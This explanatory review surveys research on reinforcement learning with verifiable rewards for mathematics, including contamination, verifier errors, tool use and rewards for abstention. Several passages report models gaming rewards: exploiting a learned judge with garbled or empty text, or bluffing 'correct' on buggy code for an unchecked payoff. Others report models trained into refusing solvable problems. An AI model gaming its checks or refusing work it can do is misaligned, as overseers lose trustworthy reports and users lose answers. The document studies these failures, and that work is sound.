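Stojanovski and colleagues attribute this to reasoning skills that carry over from one field to another, but the last column is a reason for caution. Practising games nearly doubled the model's algebra score, even though it made little progress on the games themselves. It may have learned something more general, such as finishing its answers and putting them in the place the verifier checks. The training reward included a bonus for correct formatting, and scores jumped early on partly because the model learned the format. The figures in the table exclude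 the bonus, but a verifier can still miss a correct answer in the wrong place.

Results on established benchmarks were mixed. After training on algebra, arithmetic and geometry, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct each gained half a point on GSM8K, well within the margin of error, which was more than one point. On MATH, Llama gained 1.1 points and Qwen gained 9.7.

### Fresh arithmetic and random rewards

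A large gain for Qwen on MATH is hard to interpret, because some Qwen models were probably trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of the text of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used selection from MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, and its continuations contained the right answer 53.6% of the time. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. The Qwen model completed none of the problems from a newer collection.

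This could explain why other researchers had found that Qwen models improve on MATH-500 even when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect by rewarding answers at random, with a probability of one half. Accuracy rose for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not for Llama. The chat format used in training had lowered the base model's score, and much of the rise was recovery from that drop as the model adapted to the format.

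Updates from random rewards should cancel out on average, but clipping biases them. Suppose clipping starts once a token's probability has changed by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.85 cannot reach the upper limit, which would be 1.02, so only the lower limit has an effect, and there the update pushes the probability back up. A token at 0.5 can reach both limits, 0.4 and 0.6, and gets no consistent push. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards strengthen whatever the model already considers very likely, including memorized solutions.

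To rule out memorization, they wrote a generator called RandomCalculation. It builds expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five steps, and in a separate run on 700 with ten, and tested it on 300 others of the same length. Because the exact answers often have many decimals, they gave partial credit. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the reward for an answer a when the correct value is b was

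r = 1 − 0.5·min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5·min(|a − b|/|b|, 1).

With this reward, the model improved steadily at both lengths and eventually outscored the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards brought small, unstable gains on five-step problems that faded on ten-step ones, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also needed rewards for correct answers to improve, but it never outscored the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version.

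The experiment is good evidence that the content of the reward matters, because extra practice with the format would have helped under random rewards too. It is weaker evidence about exactness. One of the five-step problems is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²,

which comes to about 8586.000365. A model that ignored the whole middle term would answer 8586 and earn 0.9998. Even a rough guess of 8500 would earn almost 0.5. A rising reward can therefore reflect better approximations as well as fewer mistakes.

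RandomCalculation also differs from MATH-500 in subject and grading, so the contrast doesn't prove that leaked problems caused all of Qwen's gains under random rewards. But it does cast doubt on any training method that has been shown to work only with Qwen models on old public benchmarks.

### Whether training adds ability or makes known answers likelier

The comparison with the best of 16 attempts is part of a wider dispute over whether training teaches a model something new or only makes it more reliable. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts has, in some sense, the ability to solve it, so people can disagree about whether it has learned anything new if training raises its success rate to 90%.

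Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Model | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 2% | 26% | 96% |
| After RLVR | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

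Training nearly doubles accuracy in a single attempt, but the model can no longer solve B at all.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, before and after RLVR. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt at each (k = 1), but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one of these, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some of the rarer ones. Distillation from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

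With so many attempts, a model could reach some correct answers by guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of finding the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rare successes. On seven AIME 2024 problems, the base model succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts. Setting aside one that was unclear, five of the remaining six had at least one valid solution. For the trained model, it was four out of six. Guessing therefore explains few of the base model's successes, though the numbers are small.

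The opposing case starts from the compounding formula. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, point out that a model which gets each of five steps right with probability 0.3 solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training raises the probability per step to 0.7, the success rate rises to 17%. Training can therefore enable a model to solve a problem that had seemed impossible without teaching it any new kind of step.

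They tested this with four invented systems of calculation. In one, strings of letters stand for numbers in base 7 and each number has a direction, so FWD(ad) + BACK(ef) means 3 − 33 = −30 and the answer is BACK(ec). They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. Of the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, and their success rate on that 22.6% averaged about 60%. The success rate on a chain closely followed the product of the success rates on its steps, as the formula predicts. But Llama and Gemma got noticeably worse at some single operations they had previously done well, because training maximizes the average reward and doesn't protect each skill.

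Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. A problem with a 0.24% success rate has a 73% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts, but only a 9% chance in 1,000. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if it fails all 128 times. Someone who allowed more attempts would say that the base model could already solve many of these problems. The two groups agree on much of the mechanism but disagree about whether to call the result a new ability.

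The harder case for the view of Yue and colleagues is a task at which the base model hardly ever succeeds. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports one, using puzzles based on the game Manufactoria. The model uses a language invented for the study to write a small program that sorts strips of coloured tape. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept every strip that contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and training that rewarded only perfect programs made no progress.

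Sun and colleagues then trained the model with partial credit, using a reward equal to the share of test strips its program handled correctly. This alone produced almost no perfect programs. When they switched back to rewarding only perfect programs, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved every puzzle in the family. Researchers call such a late jump "grokking". Partial credit seems to have made perfect programs just frequent enough for the strict reward to reinforce them.

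The recipe is not reliable. On a harder family of puzzles, the model earned slightly more partial credit but never wrote a perfect program. In tests with programs that simulate bouncing balls, the trained model could combine skills it had practised separately, but it failed almost completely when a problem needed a different kind of solution. The tasks also involve writing programs rather than calculating, so the result shows what RLVR can do under good conditions but does not show how it usually performs on sums and integrals.

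In a June 2026 study, Cai and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems that a model rarely or never solved. A stronger model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems per round, and the weaker model learned from the solutions before ordinary GRPO resumed. After three rounds, average pass@256 over five models and three benchmarks was 9.8 points above the base models' average. Ordinary RLVR lowered the base models' average by 0.5 points.

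This supports the title's claim only in part, since the new solutions came from a teacher and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation extends what a model can solve. No comparison shows how much the teacher's solutions would have helped without reinforcement learning. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B was built to reason at length, yet it solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 in one attempt before the training, so part of the improvement may come from answers that are easier to finish or extract. Ordinary RLVR also did not always lower coverage. For Qwen3-8B, it raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the curriculum did.

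### What the two views predict for calculation

For most arithmetic, both views predict that training will reduce errors. A model that can already add two digits and a carry only has to do so more reliably to add long numbers. If training cuts the error rate per step from 2% to 0.1%, the chance of completing a 100-step calculation without an error rises from 13% to 90%. The user gets the same correct sums whether this is described as making a known answer more likely, as Yue and colleagues would, or as a new ability, as Wang and colleagues would.

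The predictions differ when a calculation includes a step the model never gets right, such as an integration technique it has never learned. If RLVR only redistributes probability among known solutions, no amount of practice on such integrals will help. If RLVR can build new skills, the model should eventually solve them, provided that training builds up to them with easier problems or partial credit.

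With LADDER, Llama went from solving 2% of the test integrals with ten attempts to 82% with one. Ten attempts are too few to tell whether the training gave it new mathematical ability, as Simonds and Yoshiyama believe. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving each integral on each attempt would score 2% at pass@10 and 86% at pass@1,000. To establish that the ability was new, they would have had to sample the base model hundreds or thousands of times on each test integral.

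Losing rare solutions also matters more for integrals than for sums. A user can sample 100 formulas for an integral, differentiate each one and keep any whose derivative matches the integrand, so a base model's rare successes are useful. There is little point in sampling many answers to a sum, because a program that can check the answer can also calculate it.

### When the verifier is wrong

All these results assume that the verifier is right. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examined three widely used verifiers for mathematics that compare a model's answer with a reference by fixed rules. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But they rejected an average of 14% of correct answers, and 22% on a harder set of problems, usually because the answer was in an unexpected form. For example, a rule may not recognize "180 minutes" as "3 hours". The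 verifiers rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

A verifier that rejects equivalent forms of a correct answer could be a serious problem in calculus. For example, the integral of x²e^(Fx) can be written as e^(Fx)(F²x² − 2Fx + 2)/F³ or as e^(Fx)(x²/F − 2x/F² + 2/F³). If the verifier accepts only the first form, GRPO treats the second as a mistake and makes it less probable.

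A verifier that rejects correct answers can also make training look more effective than it is. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time but the verifier recognizes only 86% of its correct answers, so its measured accuracy is 69%. If training only teaches the model to write answers in the accepted form, its measured accuracy rises to 80% even though it makes just as many calculation errors. Numerical checks such as LADDER's avoid this problem because they compare values rather than notation.

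Huang and colleagues added a language model as a second judge of answers that a rule-based checker rejected. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, its average score on six benchmarks was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% using rules alone. They then fine-tuned a judge to recognize correct answers more reliably. It was more accurate than the original judge on a fixed set of answers, but training with it gave an average of only 55.6%, because the model began producing patterns that the judge wrongly accepted. In separate tests, empty characters or garbled text could fool judges that write out their reasoning, while judges that return only a verdict were harder to fool. A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work when training rewards a model for exploiting its errors.

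### Teaching models to call code

RLVR can also teach a model to use code for calculations. Two methods from 2025, *ToRL* and *ReTool*, let the model write code in the middle of its reasoning. An interpreter runs the code, and the model continues its reasoning with the output added to the text. The reward still depends on the final answer, so the model has to learn when to use code. *ReTool* first fine-tunes the model on worked solutions that contain code, while *ToRL* starts reinforcement learning directly from a base model.

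Both methods did better than reinforcement learning without code. On AIME 2024, *ReTool*'s 32-billion-parameter model reached 67% after 400 training steps, while training on text alone reached 40% after 1,080 steps. *ToRL*'s 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3%, about 14 points more than without tools. AIME problems require finding a method as well as calculating, so these gains don't show how many arithmetic errors the interpreter prevented. AIME answers are whole numbers, so the results are also weak evidence about formulas with several letters. On ASyMOB, the strongest models did worse when told to use Python. Training a model to choose when to call code might avoid that loss.

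Training with tools lowers the error rate of the whole system, but it does not necessarily make the model better at calculating. Zeng and colleagues forbid code in their exercises for this reason, and compare them to teaching a pupil to multiply by hand even though a calculator is faster and more reliable. The distinction matters when a model has learned to write code but has no interpreter. Wu and colleagues found valid Python programs in some of Qwen's answers to MATH-500 problems, although nothing had run them. If such an answer states what the program returned, that result is the model's own prediction, which a reader could easily mistake for the output of a real calculation.

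## Training experiments that reward admitting uncertainty

Ordinary RLVR rewards guessing more than answering "I don't know", so training should gradually eliminate admissions of ignorance. Several teams have measured the size of this effect and tried rewards for expressing doubt. Some of these rewards make a model's stated confidence much more informative, but others teach it to refuse nearly everything, including problems it can solve.

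### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to alter competition problems so that they could no longer be answered, for example by deleting a condition. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting from 1, and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7. The altered version doesn't give the starting number, so the erased number could be 7, 21, 37 or 40, for lists of 69, 35, 18 or 52 numbers respectively. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

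Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem or for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. Ordinary training contained only answerable problems, so "I don't know" always received 0. This training cut the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 30% to 8% on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, and three other models ended at 1% or lower. The models had rarely refused even before the training.

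Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. The last two columns show the results of ordinary training before the arrow and the results of training with the unanswerable problems after it.

| Model | UMWP refusals, ordinary training | UMWP refusals, 10% unanswerable | MATH-500 accuracy | AMC23 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
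| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

The largest loss of accuracy was 10 points on AMC23, or only four of the test's 40 problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost that much although it barely learned to refuse, so refusals probably do not explain its loss. It did learn to refuse, about 90% of the time, when unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training set. Larger shares of unanswerable problems also reduced accuracy more. With half the problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable tests fell from about 55% to 45%.

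The training also raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, from 1% to 94%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge. The increase could also have come from the model learning to refuse any question outside mathematics, because all their answerable tests were in mathematics.

A correct refusal can also rest on false reasoning. On the blackboard problem, the retrained model answered "I don't know" and gave as its reason that infinitely many lists fit the average. Only four do, but the reward depends only on the last line. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) tried to correct this in *Abstain-R1* by giving a reward of 0.3 for a bare refusal and 1 for a refusal that identifies what is missing, as judged by a small language model. One of their problems states that cos(arctan x) = x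 and asks for x² + y. The equation determines x², so a refusal earns full credit only if it points out that y is undefined.

Training on unanswerable problems is a limited remedy for calculation errors, because most exact symbolic tasks have an answer that the model fails to find. Shi and colleagues still give zero reward when the model admits this failure. *Abstain-R1* deducts a point for refusing a solvable problem but nothing for a wrong answer, so on a hard integral its reward favors guessing even more than ordinary RLVR does.

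The benchmark *AbstentionBench* compared more models on over 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some were GSM8K problems with everything before the final question removed. Two models with additional training in reasoning, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, including on mathematics. Their reasoning sometimes expressed doubt but still ended in a definite answer. Allowing more reasoning generally raised accuracy and lowered abstention.

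Both models learned from worked solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The Tülu 3 models are more informative because their developers released a version after each training stage. The RLVR stage lowered how often they abstained. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models represent internally that a problem has no solution but don't state this in their answers. If that is right, training impairs the expression of doubt more than the ability to detect unsolvable problems.

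### Rewards for accurate confidence

A reward can also ask for a number instead of a refusal. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to finish each answer with a confidence p between 0 and 1, and used the reward

correctness − (p − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used.

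| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

A confident wrong answer thus receives twenty times the penalty of a wrong answer given with 20% confidence. If an answer is right with probability q, the expected reward for stating confidence p is 2pq − p², which equals q² − (p − q)². This is highest when p = q. The reward is then q², which grows with q, so it favors both reporting confidence accurately and choosing the answer most likely to be right.

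Other rewards for accurate confidence can fail on the second point. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that is right half the time and states 50% confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. If it deliberately gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0% confidence, its reward is 0. A deliberately wrong answer therefore gets a higher reward on average unless the model can be right more than about 65% of the time. Damani and colleagues prove that penalties with a suitable bound, such as the Brier score, avoid this problem.

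Qwen2.5-7B, trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, reached 62.1% accuracy with RLCR and 63.0% with ordinary RLVR. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence, was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with RLVR. A model that gave 100% confidence for every answer and was right 63% of the time would also have an error of 0.37, so the RLVR model's stated confidence was probably close to useless. On mathematics problems, RLCR lowered the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with little change in accuracy.

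In these results, ordinary RLVR did not always make calibration worse. On HotpotQA, it reduced the model's calibration error from 0.53 before training. The model was still far too confident, but it was right more often. On subjects outside the training data, where the model's accuracy hardly changed, RLVR raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while RLCR lowered it to 0.21.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same reward from the confidence thresholds of Kalai and colleagues. It rescales the points so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" 2t − 1, where t is the threshold. This leaves the best decision unchanged. A model that states confidence p would answer at every threshold up to p and abstain above it. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, it earns 2p − p² for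 a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, as in the table above. After training, the user can choose any threshold, and a simple rule uses the model's confidence to decide whether to answer or refuse.

Their main measure compares right and wrong answers among those the model gives. Let SNR(t) be the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones at threshold t. The gain is

log(SNR over all thresholds / SNR(0)),

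where the first term uses right and wrong answers averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1, and SNR(0) is the ratio when the model answers everything. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, their version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a gain of 0.806, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. In plain terms (with natural logarithms), using confidence to filter answers multiplied the small model's ratio of right to wrong answers by 2.2 and GPT-5's by 1.2.

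The comparison does not show which model is more reliable overall. GPT-5 solved 68.0% of the problems and the 4-billion-parameter model 38.5%. Together with the gains, these figures imply that GPT-5 gave about 2.6 right answers for each wrong one over the range of thresholds, and the smaller model about 1.4. GPT-5 was also only prompted for its confidence, with no special training for this test. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, reached a gain of 0.515 when prompted the same way.

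Two comparisons within the experiment are better evidence about the method. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same small model gave a gain of 0.101 and an accuracy of 36.1%, so the new reward improved the confidence estimates without reducing accuracy. But training a model to write down its confidence may be unnecessary, because using the success estimate of PPO's additional network as the confidence gave the highest gain, 1.202.

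The version with a gain of 0.806 stated a confidence for each step of its final solution, and training multiplied these to get the confidence in the whole solution. This follows the compounding formula, which assumes that errors in different steps are independent. Wu and colleagues found that errors tend to occur together, so the model can state 80% for each of ten steps in a wrong solution and still report a
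suitably low 11% overall. Using the lowest step confidence instead of the product made the confidence in individual steps more informative.

The skill partly carried over to SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. A version of the model trained only on mathematics had a gain of 0.411 on this test, close to GPT-5's 0.498. But it answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.459, so it was better at ranking its answers by reliability than at estimating how often they were right.

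### Why stating the threshold in the prompt failed at first

Wu and colleagues first tried a more direct approach. Each training prompt stated a random threshold t, and the reward penalized wrong answers by t/(1 − t), as Kalai and colleagues propose. The model's refusal rate hardly depended on t, although this reward should have taught it to answer freely at low thresholds and cautiously at high ones. It refused too often when wrong answers carried no penalty, and it still gave wrong answers at the maximum threshold. Wu and colleagues concluded that random thresholds make the training signal too noisy.

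He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more specific cause in GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a group of eight responses to one question, suppose six are wrong and two are "I don't know", which earns 0. At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer earns −1. The mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each "I don't know" gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer earns −9. The mean and standard deviation are both nine times as large, so the advantages are the same.

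The size of the penalty can therefore matter only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and refusals together. Such groups were rare and became rarer during training, so although every prompt included the threshold, the updates did almost nothing to train the model to respond to it.

Removing the division restores the signal, but questions with high thresholds can then dominate the training, because the penalty reaches 99 points at a threshold of 0.99. To counter this, He and colleagues multiply all the points at threshold t by (1 − t)^b and raise b steadily from 0 to 1. By the end, a right answer earns 1 − t points and a wrong one loses t. A model that is right with probability q can then expect q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t = q − t points from answering, so it should still answer exactly when q exceeds t.

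With these changes, one version of Qwen3-4B responded to the stated threshold on eight benchmarks. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, refusals rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with three comparison methods, including the original threshold training, barely responded to the threshold. This is strong evidence that the earlier failure came from the training procedure and not from a limit of small models. But at a threshold of 0.9, accuracy should be at least 90%, well above the 81% the model reached.

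### How a reward for silence takes over

A simpler approach gives "I don't know" a fixed reward. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. On multiple-choice medical questions, how often the models abstained depended sharply on this reward. Granite-3.3-2B never abstained at a reward of −0.5, but abstained on 7% of questions at −0.25, 78% at 0 and all of them at 0.3. Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41% at 0.3.

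With a reward of 0.3 for admitting uncertainty, answering has the higher expected reward if the model's chance of being right is above 65%. Granite's average accuracy was below 50%, so caution was appropriate, but its chance of being right was presumably above 65% on some questions. Maximizing expected reward would have meant continuing to answer those.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how training can overshoot in this way. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, and let v be the log-odds, log(a/(1 − a)). If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ and "I don't know" earns 0, ordinary policy-gradient training moves v in proportion to

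a(1 − a)·[q − λ(1 − q) − β(v − v₀)].

Here q is the probability that an answer would be right, v₀ is the starting value of v, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The factor a(1 − a) multiplies everything in the brackets, so once the model answers only one time in a thousand, both the reward and the pull back toward the reference have a thousandth of their strength. The model then stays stuck at almost never answering.

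If every question had its own v, this would do little harm, because each v would settle close to the right decision. In a real network, the questions share parameters. Suppose λ is 4.5, so that answering has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being correct is above 82%, and the model solves half the questions with probability 95% and the other half with probability 20%. Answering then scores an average of 0.725 on the easy questions and −3.4 on the hard ones, or −1.34 overall. The hard questions lower the shared tendency to answer, so the model stops answering the easy ones too. As it does, the average reward rises from −1.34 to 0, which looks like an improvement on the training curve, although answering only the easy questions would have averaged 0.36.

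Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions. They tracked 500 questions that the model answered very reliably. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability stayed at 1.000, so that signal had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering by step 10, but it recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

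The collapse happens only when answering every question loses points on average, and Che and colleagues built their training sets to meet this condition. They point out that earlier experiments without runaway refusals used a penalty of only 1, and probably easier questions. Che and colleagues tested only factual recall and one family of models, so the collapse may be faster or slower for sums and integrals.

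Their remedy is close to RLCR. The model always answers during training and reports its confidence, and the threshold applies only when people use the model. They advise giving correctness more weight than calibration, whereas RLCR weights the two equally. With equal weights, a model that states 0% confidence gets 0 whether it is right or wrong, as the table of rewards shows, so the reward doesn't favor correct answers. With their version, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and it answered more questions. A simple classifier read the confidence from the model's activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have stated it in words.

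Other teams keep "I don't know" as an option but adjust its reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search for information, sets the reward for abstaining on each question at one minus the model's estimated success rate and lowers it if refusals become too common. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports that with a fixed reward of 0.4 for abstaining, ordinary training made Qwen3-1.7B-Base abstain on everything. The paper's own method ended with 21% right answers and 58% abstentions, leaving 21% wrong. The model of He and colleagues also treated abstention as an action but did not end up always abstaining, possibly because many of its training prompts had low thresholds, at which answering was well rewarded. Nobody has tested this explanation.

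### A condition for honest answers to survive

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked whether one can predict a collapse before training starts. They consider rewards that pay for one response without checking it. For example, a test can prove that a program has a bug but cannot prove that it has none. Suppose a model earns b for calling any program correct, and r for calling a program buggy and giving an input on which it fails. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only if the input works. According to their analysis, which is approximate, a GRPO step without division by the standard deviation makes the model more honest exactly when

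p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- p̃ is the average probability that an honest attempt succeeds. The average gives each buggy program the weight h(1 − h), where h is the probability that the model calls it buggy, so programs on which the model has settled count for little.
- r is the payment for an attempt that passes the check, and b is the payment for the unchecked response.
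- κ measures the pull from programs that really are correct, on which the model rightly learns to say "correct". It equals s·W_o·c/(W_t·b).
- W_o and W_t are the sums of h(1 − h) over the correct programs and the buggy ones.
- c is how much more "correct" earns than "buggy", on average, when the program is correct.
- s is the effect of an update from a correct program on the model's verdict about a buggy one, relative to the effect of an update from another buggy program.

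If κ is zero, honesty grows when an attempt gets a higher average reward than a bluff. If κ is above zero, the attempt's reward has to be higher by some margin. In the two code models that Bottman and Oblomkov studied, 1 + κ started at about 2 and fell during training as the models settled on the correct programs. When an attempt was worth 1.25 times a bluff, both models first bluffed on nearly every buggy program and then partly recovered. At a ratio of 3, the reward for finding bugs was too high, and both models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy.

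The title refers to the success rate, which rises as the model practises. If it rises quickly enough, honest attempts can become worthwhile before the model stops making them. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov used logic problems in which a model must determine whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They set the starting ratio slightly too low, at 0.95. One group of runs rewarded attempts that passed a check. A control group rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, so better attempts earned nothing extra. All four checked runs recovered, while all four control runs collapsed. Because the initial average reward was the same, the difference must come from the model improving at the task.

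They also applied the condition to abstention on GSM8K, where "I don't know" is the response with a guaranteed score. It is never the right response, so κ is zero. Adding λ to every score gives λ for abstaining, 1 + λ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, without changing any comparison. The condition becomes p(1 + λ)/λ > 1, or λ < p/(1 − p). Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the critical penalty is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

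| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy at which answering pays | pr/b at the start | Problems answered after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1.90 | 97% to 99% |
| 1.88 | 65% | 1.07 | 97% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 0.94 | 94% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 0.78 | 1% or fewer |

At the highest penalty, the model refused to answer even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At a penalty of 2.93, the condition also predicts a collapse, but the model's accuracy on the training problems it answered rose above the required 75% within 40 steps, and it continued to answer. At a penalty of 9.38, the required accuracy was 90%, and the model reached at most 80% before it stopped answering.

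Accuracy also rose to 79% in the runs with the lowest penalty. The model abstained on almost nothing in those runs, so it was getting better at the problems. The rise at 2.93 alone wouldn't show this, because the model might only have stopped attempting hard problems. These results suggest starting with a mild penalty and raising it once the model has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov found that such a schedule preserves honest answers in the logic problems, though they didn't test it on arithmetic.

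The condition also fits the medical questions of Jha and colleagues, on which it was not tested. Adding 1 to all their points makes r equal to 2 and b equal to the reward for abstaining plus 1. Before training, Granite was right on 48% of the questions it answered and Qwen on 71%.

| Model | Reward for "I don't know" | pr/b at the start | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.5 | 1.92 | 0% |
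| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.25 | 1.28 | 7% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0 | 0.96 | 78% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0.3 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0 | 1.41 | 16% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.3 | 1.09 | 41% |

Mass abstention appears in both rows with values below 1 and in no others. This agreement is encouraging but not a strict test, because standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shifts the critical value. Most of Bottman and Oblomkov's results also come from one or two runs per setting, on models with at most 3.8 billion parameters.

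### Silence, warnings and better calculation

A model can give fewer wrong answers because it calculates better or because it answers less often. Jha and colleagues also trained Granite-3.3-2B on MATH, and their results make it unusually easy to tell these explanations apart. In two of the versions below, the model learned from examples containing "I don't know" before reinforcement learning began.

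| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 50.4% | – | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% | 66% |
| "I don't know" on random questions, then reinforcement learning | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% | 57% |
| "I don't know" on questions the model had got wrong, then reinforcement learning | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% | 39% |

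The models in the second and fourth rows have almost the same share of wrong answers, about a third. The second-row model reached that share by solving more problems. The fourth-row model abstained on 44% of the problems and was less accurate on the rest than the untrained model had been. The two would look equally good if only the share of wrong answers were reported. The trained models' test sets had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between 66.0% and 21.3% right answers is far too large to be chance.

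Reinforcement learning alone produced no abstentions on MATH, even though "I don't know" earned a higher reward than a wrong answer. Before training, the model abstained on only about 0.03% of the problems. With eight responses per question, roughly one group in 400 would contain an abstention, so GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce. On the multiple-choice questions, which listed "I don't know" as an option, the model chose it 6.6% of the time before training.

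On those medical questions, Qwen-3-4B did lower its error rate by abstaining. At a reward of 0.3, wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% and right answers from 67.5% to 48.0%, so it lost nearly as many right answers as wrong ones. It still chose when to abstain better than chance, since abstaining on 41% of the questions at random would have left about 19% wrong and 40% right.

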